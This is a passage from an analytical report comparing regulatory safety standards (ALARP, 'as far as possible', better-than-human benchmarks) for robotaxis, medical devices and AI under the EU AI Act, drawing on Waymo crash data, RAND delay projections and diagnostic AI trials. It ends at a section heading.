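Engineers have debated a similar combination when discussing vehicle standards. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) identifies "avoidance of unreasonable risk" as the central principle of two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Neither standard defines safety as outperforming a human driver. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the British car industry, asked the Law Commissions for both conditions: "a positive risk balance while avoiding unreasonable risks". It took the wording from a 2020 ISO technical report.

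Whether the second condition adds anything depends on what makes a risk unreasonable. A 2019 white paper by a group of carmakers and suppliers, including BMW, Audi and Intel, defined an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts, and made a positive risk balance its guiding principle. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which proposes a longer list of criteria, says the white paper could have linked its objective to its definition more clearly. A 2021 paper by Favaro, cited in *Risk Management Core* (2023), examines how positive risk balance relates to "absence of unreasonable risk".

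The 4-death fleet shows why the meaning matters:

| A risk is unreasonable if | The 4-death fleet |
|---|---|
| it exceeds that of a competent and careful driver (6 deaths) | Passes |
| the company could remove it at a proportionate cost | Fails if the sensor is affordable |
| people would find that particular hazard intolerable, whatever the total | Depends on how the 4 people died |

Under the first of these definitions, the condition is another comparison with human drivers, and under the second it is close to ALARP. Under the third, a car that rarely recognises highway workers would fail, even if it saved many lives elsewhere. ISO 21448 allows both ALARP and positive risk balance.

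A good reason to keep the two conditions separate is that a positive overall balance sets no limit on how bad the result may be in any one situation. The carmakers' white paper would allow a slightly worse result than a human driver's in rare situations, provided that the overall balance was positive. A separate ban on unreasonable risk can set a limit for each situation, but only if regulators do not define "unreasonable" by the same overall comparison.

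UN Regulation No. 185 leaves open how its two conditions relate to each other. Of these two conditions, the list of key points in Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* mentions only the comparison with the driver. The regulation has one formal step left. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted after a six-month period in which governments can object. *Managing Inherent Risk*, published in August 2026, still described the lack of clarity about what safety means in automated driving regulation as an obstacle to bringing the vehicles to market.

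### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

Some European law requires more than ALARP. The European Commission lost its court case against the British duty in 2007, but three years later it took a similar position on medical devices. European directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". ISO 14971, the international standard for managing those risks, treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost.

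The Commission objected in 2010, and ISO then worked with it on a clarification for the European edition of the standard, published in 2012. Until then, manufacturers had commonly scored each risk by its probability and severity and taken no further action on the lowest scores. Under the clarification, they had to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

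Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, describe how the organisations that certify medical devices then reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". At least one trade publication advised companies that wanted to weigh the economic impact of a risk to do so in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures, which in this field seems to mean roughly current good practice, as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. The ban on considering cost may therefore have affected companies' documentation more than their safety measures.

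The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices kept the duty but defined it. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Turning the power down would make it less likely to burn the patient, but below a certain level it would no longer work, so the manufacturer need not go that far. A device is also unacceptable if its remaining risks, taken together, outweigh its benefits, even if nobody can make it safer.

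Applied to the taxi fleet, the three versions of the duty give different results:

| Safety measure | ALARP with a factor of 10 | As far as possible, ignoring cost | As far as possible, preserving the benefit-risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor at £6 million a year | Required | Required | Required |
| Sensor at £60 million a year | Company may refuse | Required | Required |
| Limiting every taxi to 5 mph | Company may refuse if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate | Required | Not required, because the taxis would be almost useless |

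The stopping point in the last column does not depend directly on the company's costs, but they can still matter, because a measure that makes a device too expensive to sell also deprives patients of its benefits. ISO's guidance recognises this but warns manufacturers not to use it as a reason for accepting unnecessary risk.

### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission reused the medical-device wording when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 9 covers how providers must manage the risks of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. The proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and to leave only residual risks that were "judged acceptable". It omitted the medical-device regulation's reference to the benefit-risk ratio, which suggested that the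 Commission intended the narrow reading, under which providers cannot take cost into account.

Both of the EU's lawmaking bodies tried to soften the duty. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted it to cover only risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that "as far as possible" be changed to "as far as technically feasible".

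The final Act, adopted in 2024, contains Parliament's "as far as technically feasible" and the Council's limit to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, but not "reasonably judged". It is therefore ambiguous about cost. A £60 million sensor is technically feasible, so Parliament's phrase appears to require it, but a provider could argue that it cannot "reasonably" reduce a risk that costs so much to remove.

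The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance, including the one on risk management.

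#### Would ALARP have been better?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote before the final negotiations and recommended ALARP as a possible compromise. They argue that it is more workable than "as far as possible" because developers can always add one more safeguard to an AI system, and ALARP gives them a point at which to stop, unlike a rule that ignores cost. ALARP also favours caution and can require more as the risk grows. They think this suits AI, which they expect to pose some unlikely but very serious risks.

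Fraser and Bello y Villarino also think ALARP would make companies more candid about cost. Every company stops adding safeguards at some point, and cost will influence where. If a rule forbids a company to mention cost, the company has a reason to hide the calculation or to call its stopping point the "state of the art". What counts as state of the art is then decided by the practice of large companies or by standards bodies, whose members come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept from AI, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. Under ALARP, a company would have to explain why a safeguard was not worth its cost, and others could challenge the explanation.

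They acknowledge the objections that weighing costs against risks to people's rights involves political judgements that engineers have no special authority to make, and that commercial providers will tend to resolve doubts in their own favour. They also acknowledge that "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not tolerate careless companies. They answer these objections by giving uncertainty and risk more weight than cost, and by having regulators and affected groups help decide what is acceptable.

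That answer is a large concession, because ALARP makes companies candid about costs only if somebody checks their calculation. In Britain, HSE inspectors can demand the calculation, and the company bears the burden of proof in court. The AI Act lets many providers certify their own systems. A provider that would hide its costs under a safer-than-humans rule could exaggerate them under ALARP. ALARP also relies heavily on current practice. The main difference is that HSE must first recognise a practice as good enough, which is a reason to involve a public regulator in setting AI standards under either rule.

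The best reply to Fraser and Bello y Villarino is that the medical-device regulation already defined a third option besides ALARP and an endless duty to reduce risk. Under this option, the duty stops when further precautions would do more harm than good to the people the device serves. Copying that definition into Article 9 would have given providers a stopping point without allowing them to trade other people's safety against their own costs. The drawback is that providers would have to pay almost any price for a very small reduction in risk, as long as the system remained useful and available, and small providers might leave the market as a result.

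ALARP is also hard to apply to some of the harms that Article 9 covers. British officials have a standard value for preventing a death, but none for preventing a hiring system from rejecting a qualified applicant because of their race. A provider could still judge whether the cost of preventing such a rejection was grossly disproportionate, but not with the formula that engineers use for a chemical plant.

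## Which human to compare with, and how to measure the difference

Road deaths and injuries are easier to count than unfair hiring decisions. But a company that wants to show its driverless taxis are safer than human drivers must still choose which drivers to compare them with, on which roads and in which cars, and each choice can change the result.

### The average driver and the sober driver

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, saying that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) complains in its headline that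 the human standard is too low.

In the taxi example, human drivers as a whole would cause 12 deaths over a billion miles, and careful drivers would cause 6. Those two figures are consistent if people drive a tenth of the miles drunk or distracted and cause 6.6 of the 12 deaths on those miles. The other 5.4 deaths occur over the remaining 900 million miles, or 6 per billion miles.

The careful drivers' crash rate is hard to measure because calculating it requires knowing how many miles they drive. Police often record that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive. If drunk drivers accounted for a fifth of the miles in the example instead of a tenth, the careful drivers' rate would be 6.75, not 6. Partly for this reason, Waymo (2026) compares its taxis with all human drivers. It also aims to measure how the taxis change the present level of harm,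 which includes harm from drunk driving. When it tests how its software avoids collisions, it uses a stricter comparison, with a sober driver who is looking at the hazard.

### Matching the roads, the cars and the crashes

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers it unfair to compare a new robotaxi driving slowly on good roads with a population that includes high-risk young drivers, 20-year-old cars and dangerous weather. Waymo's published method tries to remove several of these differences:

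1. **Roads.** The human figures come from state records for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, without freeways.
2. **Neighbourhoods.** Dense districts have more crashes per mile. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own taxis drive there.
3. **Severity.** Waymo has had to report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while police records leave out many small crashes. The main comparisons use only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.
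4. **Under-reporting.** An American government estimate is that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this.
5. **Vehicles.** Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than they have, although a count of crashes would make it look twice as dangerous.

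Some differences remain. Crashes are more common late at night, but the mileage records are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust the comparison for time of day. The comparison doesn't cover snow, because the cities where Waymo operates get very little. The main human benchmark includes both old and new cars.

### Waymo's record

A 2025 paper by Waymo researchers, Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the same paper divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles, and the reduction in serious-injury crashes had grown to 95 percent.

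| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The 95 percent figure rests on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, random variation means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so one or two may be missing from the count.

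The figure for all injuries is based on far more crashes, about 183 compared with an expected 1,024, and does not depend much on the correction for under-reporting. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82.

These results would also hold if the comparison were with careful drivers rather than average ones. To match Waymo's injury rate, careful drivers would need fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems unlikely, since careful drivers still get hit by careless ones.

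#### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with under-reporting by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi total, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78 percent of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that a person might have reported, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than theirs, close to the company's own figure.

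The agreement is weaker in individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer reportable crashes, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference, and the study's figures support this. Human drivers in the two areas had almost the same rate of injury crashes, but San Francisco police recorded only about half as many crashes of all kinds per mile as police in Phoenix.

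The two studies also give different crash rates for San Francisco's human drivers. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.9 after Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the corrected figures almost match Waymo's. The San Francisco figures probably differ because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urbanised area around the city, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive. Waymo's choice suits the question better, but it has a large effect on the result. Its taxis have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on its own benchmark, and would have about 64 percent fewer on the wider one.

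Teoh and colleagues add two cautions about the injury figures. About half of the Waymos in the reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Nearly half of those crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can work out how much of the taxis' advantage comes from slower roads.

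Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found that the taxis had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86 and 90 percent against human drivers in the newest cars. Those figures imply that people in the newest cars had about 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Newer cars therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

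The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reports are Waymo's own accounts, but the pattern agrees with the insurance data.

One of the 78 shows a gap in Waymo's method. After a routing error, a taxi that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A car swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this one, in which nothing touches its vehicle, because police databases do not count untouched vehicles either. That treats robotaxis and human drivers equally, but if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do,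 the comparison will miss some of the harm.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record reveals much. Suppose human drivers cause deaths at an average rate of λ per mile. If a robotaxi fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−λ*n*). A clean record is good evidence that the fleet is safer once that chance falls to 5 percent:

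e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ

RAND, an American research organisation, made this calculation in 2016 using the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes RAND's estimate that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the argument had two predecessors in aerospace, which RAND's researchers did not mention.

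The fleet must drive the 275 million miles without a death. With one death it would need about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million.

A small improvement takes far longer to demonstrate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a system is 20 percent safer. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer system about 44, but a count of 44 commonly varies by 6 or 7 by chance. The paper criticizes such estimates for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

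Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's threshold, but they include at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo had been in only one, the probability of a result that low by chance would be below 2 percent. With two, it would be about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and publishes no separate comparison for them.

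#### Software updates

All these calculations treat the fleet as one driver whose skill never changes. But a robotaxi company keeps changing its software, and the International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018) warns that an upgrade can radically change how a self-driving car performs. Koopman makes the same point about new equipment and new operating areas. An update can introduce a serious fault even after the old version has driven millions of miles safely.

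Waymo combines all its software versions in one total, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The newest versions contribute the most miles, since the fleet has grown so quickly. In late 2025 the taxis were covering almost 15 million miles a month. At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about 57 injury crashes over that distance, so if a new version ran for a month, a clear increase in injuries would soon show. But human drivers would have only about three serious-injury crashes and a third of a fatal crash. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to compare deaths, the company will probably have replaced the software several times.

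For this reason, a company can use the crash record to confirm an earlier decision to deploy, but not to decide whether to release the next version. Waymo makes that decision with a safety case, using tests and simulations to argue that the new version is free of unreasonable risk. Waymo says its comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

### Doctors with books, colleagues and AI

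In medicine the choice of human matters even more, because doctors rarely work from memory alone. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, in which Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. The doctors could consult reference materials.

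| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors with references correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Letting the doctors use references was an important improvement in the design, because a doctor without them is an artificially weak comparison. In Microsoft's first report on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the doctors could not use search engines or other outside sources, and they solved only about 20 percent of the journal's cases. Different doctors took part in each study, so references may not explain the whole rise to 36 percent.

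A generalist with references may still be the wrong comparison for the hardest cases, because a hospital would normally call in specialists. The emergency cases are closer to decisions a generalist might make alone, and the system's lead on them is smaller but still large. The percentages measure correct diagnoses, not harm. A system that is wrong less often could still do more harm if its errors were more dangerous, for example if it tended to miss heart attacks while doctors tended to miss rashes.

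The Swedish mammography trial compared two ways of working in real clinics. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan without AI, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

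Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8 percent. The radiologists using AI raised no more false alarms. At these rates, screening would miss 195 of every 1,000 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Interim results also showed a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (2026).

Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate of these cancers is a closer measure of harm than the detection rate, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have made the woman ill. As with road deaths, the more important outcome is rarer and so harder to measure.

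Neither study settles whether AI should work alone. Microsoft compared AI with doctors who were not using it, and the Swedish trial always kept a radiologist in charge. A hospital deciding whether to remove the doctor would need to compare the AI alone with a doctor who uses the same AI. The pair might do better, because the doctor catches some of the AI's mistakes, or worse, because the doctor overrules it when it is right. But if the hospital has no doctor available and patients would otherwise wait for months, the fair comparison is between using the AI alone and leaving patients to wait.

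So the right human to compare with is whoever would do the work if the hospital rejected the system, with whatever help that person would really have. Increasingly, that help will include AI.

### When the human baseline moves

Suppose a new diagnostic system solves 60 percent of Microsoft's emergency cases. Doctors using reference materials solve 47 percent, so the system meets the better-than-human bar. But if a hospital already has a system that solves 80 percent, replacing it with the new one would lead to more wrong diagnoses. The bar fails here because it compares the new system with a doctor working without AI, when the hospital's actual alternative is the system it already has.

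Regulators could keep the old baseline, which is easy to plan for, but each year it becomes a worse guide to whether a new system would make anyone safer. They could instead update the baseline to follow current human performance, but that figure can change for reasons unrelated to safety. If doctors who rely on AI lose some of their unaided skill, the standard for new systems falls. If cautious people are the first to switch to robotaxis, the remaining human drivers will be worse on average, and a mediocre robotaxi will beat them more easily. Eventually there may be too few unaided humans left to measure. Once AI is standard in breast screening, few ethics committees would let researchers withhold it from 50,000 women to find out how radiologists perform without it.

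A third possibility is to compare each new system with current practice, including the AI already in use. The comparison stays relevant, but it is no longer really with humans. It is closer to GAMAB, the French railway principle of matching existing systems. Developers of general-purpose models already face a similar choice when they decide whether to measure risk against older tools or rival models.

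ALARP avoids the problem because it depends on what the company could practicably do now. If AI-supported screening finds more cancers with less work, a clinic that still uses two unaided radiologists would struggle to explain why it has not switched, even if those radiologists outperform the radiologists of ten years ago.

### Which rule is harder to check

ALARP requires different evidence, about what each safety measure achieves, and crash counts are a very poor source of it. The hypothetical company could use crash counts to show within about a year that its fleet is safer than human drivers. Human drivers would cause 12 deaths on average over a billion miles, and would cause 6 or fewer by chance less than 5 percent of the time. A fleet that averages 4 deaths over the same distance would cause 6 or fewer almost nine times out of ten.

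Suppose the company wants to show that the extra sensor lowers the rate from 4 to 3, and runs some taxis with it and some without. After *n* billion miles in each group, it expects 4*n* deaths without the sensor and 3*n* with it, a difference of *n*. Chance typically shifts that difference by about √(7*n*). For the usual 95 percent confidence, *n* has to be about 1.6 times √(7*n*), which takes roughly 19 billion miles in each group, and most companies would have stopped using that sensor by then.

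Engineers therefore have to estimate the benefit in other ways. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what the company's software would have done in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A company could replay the same crashes with and without a new sensor. Because the situations would be identical, this would remove most of the random variation. The estimate depends on how accurate the simulation is, and the company usually owns both the simulator and the data.

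Before launch, the better-than-human bar is harder to check than ALARP, at least for rare harms, because the driving record it depends on does not exist yet. An inspector applying ALARP can already examine the design, ask which measures the company rejected, and test its reasons. After a few hundred million miles, the better-than-human bar becomes the easier rule to check for injuries. Teoh and colleagues could check Waymo's claim from outside the company because federal rules require crash reports and Waymo publishes its mileage. No other robotaxi company in their data released enough mileage for the same check, and no federal rule requires companies to release it.

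## Whether a stricter rule costs lives through delay

Regulators can compare robotaxis with human drivers only because they have already let some robotaxis onto the road. Holding a fleet back delays that evidence and, if the fleet is safer than human drivers, leads to more deaths. Defenders of the better-than-human standard say that requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) holds fleets back in this way, and British ministers cited the risk of delay as a reason for not setting a higher standard for self-driving vehicles.

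### RAND's projection

In their 2017 RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many people might die because of delay. They compared three rules, which would let Americans buy highly automated cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. Where human drivers would cause 12 deaths, as in the taxi example, cars that just met these rules would cause 10.8, 3 and 1.2 respectively.

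In outline, the model multiplies each year's miles by the death rate, separately for human drivers and automated cars, and compares the total with a future that has no automated cars. The user supplies everything else. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list the inputs:

- how fast driving would grow anyway, and how much safer ordinary cars become;
- when automated cars arrive, how widely they spread and whether they make people travel more;
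- how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade cars already on the road.

The model does not predict any of these, so its results are projections from chosen assumptions. Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of them. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. At best it made little difference, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over the first 15 years, the 10 percent rule led to fewer deaths in nearly every case, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

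RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before they go on sale in the late scenario. Kalra and Groves assume that the software learns mainly from driving on varied roads, so keeping the cars off the market also slows their improvement. They consider it implausible that the cars would improve quickly without widespread use.

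The study is good evidence against requiring near-perfection, but ALARP does not require that. A car only 10 percent safer than human drivers could satisfy ALARP if its maker had taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

The comparison also assumes that cars admitted as 10 percent safer really are. Kalra and Paddock had already concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot establish this before release. Showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths would take more than 20 billion miles, over four times as many as showing a 20 percent reduction. An official applying the 10 percent rule could easily admit a car that was slightly less safe than human drivers.

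RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND states that neither he nor the companies influenced the report.

### What has happened since

Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020. Driverless taxis came first, and they still account for very little driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that passengers took about 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. But Waymo covered almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of all American driving.

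Safety has improved much faster than use has spread. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is well beyond the study's 10 percent starting point, which casts doubt on the assumption that cars need mass use to improve. This does not show that regulators should have kept Waymo's cars off the road, because the company also learned from millions of driverless miles in traffic. The comparison is also limited because Waymo's taxis operate in areas the company selects, whereas the study concerned cars for the general public.

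Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo first expressed its record as crashes avoided in September 2026, counting 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles. This probably overstates how many more injury crashes would have happened if Waymo had been delayed. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger, and people who drive themselves do not make those empty trips. If only half the taxis' total mileage replaced human driving, the taxis prevented about 330 injury crashes. But human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so some of Waymo's empty miles do replace human ones.

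### A year's delay for the taxi fleet

Suppose that fitting the extra sensor before launch would delay the hypothetical taxi fleet by a year. Human drivers would cause 12 deaths in that year, while the fleet would have caused 4, so the delay would result in 8 more deaths. The sensor would then prevent one death a year, so the fleet would need to run for eight years to offset the delay.

The company could also launch now and fit the sensor a year later:

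| Option | Deaths in the first year | Deaths in each later year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, never fit the sensor | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Wait a year and launch with the sensor | 12 | 3 | 39 |
| Launch now and fit the sensor after a year | 4 | 3 | 31 |

For other fleets, the upgrade takes *t*(*H* − *S*)/*d* years to prevent as many deaths as the delay caused, where *t* is the delay in years, *H* and *S* are the yearly deaths with human drivers and with the fleet, and *d* is the number of deaths the upgrade prevents each year. Discounting future safety benefits at 1.5 percent a year, as HSE recommends, lengthens the eight years to about eight and a half. The taxis might not last that long, and the next model would probably have the sensor anyway.

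Waiting looks much better under some assumptions. If only half the taxis' miles replaced human driving, a year without them would lead to two additional deaths instead of eight, and the sensor would prevent two deaths in two years. The fleet might also start small, covering 100 million miles in its first year and a billion in each later year. Losing only the first year would then lead to 0.8 additional deaths, but if the delay also pushed the expansion back by a year, the total would again be nearly eight.

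The figure of eight lives is also a forecast by a company that wants to launch. If the fleet would actually cause 13 deaths a year, delaying the launch by a year would save one life. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that developers should follow the industry's safety standards to justify such predictions.

#### Does ALARP force the company to wait?

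A stricter rule usually does not cause deaths through delay if the company can add the upgrade later. MOD's *Journey to ALARP* (2019), guidance for people who manage military equipment, allows the person responsible to declare a risk tolerable and ALARP now, and to set an action and a due date for keeping it that way. The taxi company could launch on the same terms, with a date for fitting the sensor.

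A company also does not have to wait for new inventions, because even the stricter legal word "practicable" covers only measures that are possible with current knowledge and invention, according to the MOD slides.

ALARP can cause delay if the sensor is already recognised good practice. In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), HSE expects new plant to meet current good practice from the start, so a taxi company under the same regime could not expect permission to launch without the sensor.

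Proving compliance also takes time. For this fleet, delaying deployment by six months for a safety review leads to four more deaths. The delay is justified if the review uncovers a fault that would have killed one person a year for more than four years, but not if it only produces more paperwork. The nuclear companies' complaints about ALARP are partly about such paperwork. A regulator can shorten a review that adds only paperwork without lowering the standard.

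### Do lives lost by waiting count as a "sacrifice"?

If the company has to choose between waiting and never fitting the sensor, British guidance does not let it count the eight extra deaths as part of the "sacrifice" in Lord Justice Asquith's test. This is because HSE leaves out costs that fall on others and risks outside the duty-holder's control.

HSE reasons that the railway that raises its fares cannot control whether people drive instead, or work out the effect on overall risk, because too many other things affect that choice. This is a weaker reason for ignoring the deaths here, because removing a billion miles of taxi service has a larger and more predictable effect than a small rise in fares.

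The rule also produces an odd result, because the company's own lost income does count. Over nine years the sensor prevents nine deaths, worth £18 million at £2 million each. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to £180 million to prevent them. The sensor costs £54 million at £6 million a year, which leaves £126 million for income lost by waiting. A company that would permanently lose £130 million of income could therefore refuse to wait, but one that would lose £100 million could not, although the same eight lives are at stake.

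If the guidance did count the eight deaths, the natural method would be to subtract them from the benefit, as HSE does when a measure moves risk to other people. Waiting would then prevent one death on balance over the ten years. With a factor of 10, that would justify spending at most £20 million, less than the £54 million cost, so ALARP would not require the company to wait. It would still require the company to fit the sensor a year after launch, because that prevents nine deaths for the same cost.

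The MOD already partly counts what people lose when an activity stops. Its definition of cost includes the loss of defence capability. In exceptional circumstances, it also allows an activity to continue at a risk that is not ALARP if not carrying it out would endanger safety or national security more. The activity must stop when those circumstances end, and the person in charge must start looking for improvements at once.

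HSE gives private companies no such exception, but it can consider more when it writes rules than a company can when it follows them. It considers the side effects of each option, since banning one solvent, for example, may lead firms to use a more dangerous one. It also counts the loss of things people value, such as convenience and choice. A regulator deciding when taxis must have the sensor could therefore count the eight lives, even though the company could not. This division is sensible because the company has an incentive to exaggerate how many lives its taxis would save, but it works only if the regulator makes the estimate.

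#### Losing lives through higher prices

A strict rule can also cause deaths without delaying anything, by making the safer service more expensive and so pushing people towards a more dangerous one. Evans and Addison estimated this effect for railways in *Interactions Between Rail and Road Safety in Great Britain* (2009). Per kilometre, travellers were about ten times as likely to be killed in a car as on a train. But for whole journeys, and counting other people killed, driving caused only about twice as many deaths, largely because rail passengers face danger walking to and from stations.

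One paper estimated that a 5 percent rise in rail fares would move about 15 million of Britain's roughly one billion yearly rail journeys to cars, causing about 1.5 extra deaths a year. It concluded that this effect is small for most sensible safety measures, but may be as large as the intended benefit for very expensive ones.

For the taxis, the higher fares needed to pay for the sensor would cause very few deaths. Assume that a fare is £2 a mile and that each 1 percent rise sends 1 percent of passengers back to driving. The £6 million sensor would then raise fares by 0.3 percent and cause about 0.03 extra deaths a year. It would have to cost about £220 million a year to cancel the one life it saves. Even if the company had to spend up to 10 times the value of the safety benefit, it could refuse the sensor at a much lower cost than that.

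### When fitting it later does not work

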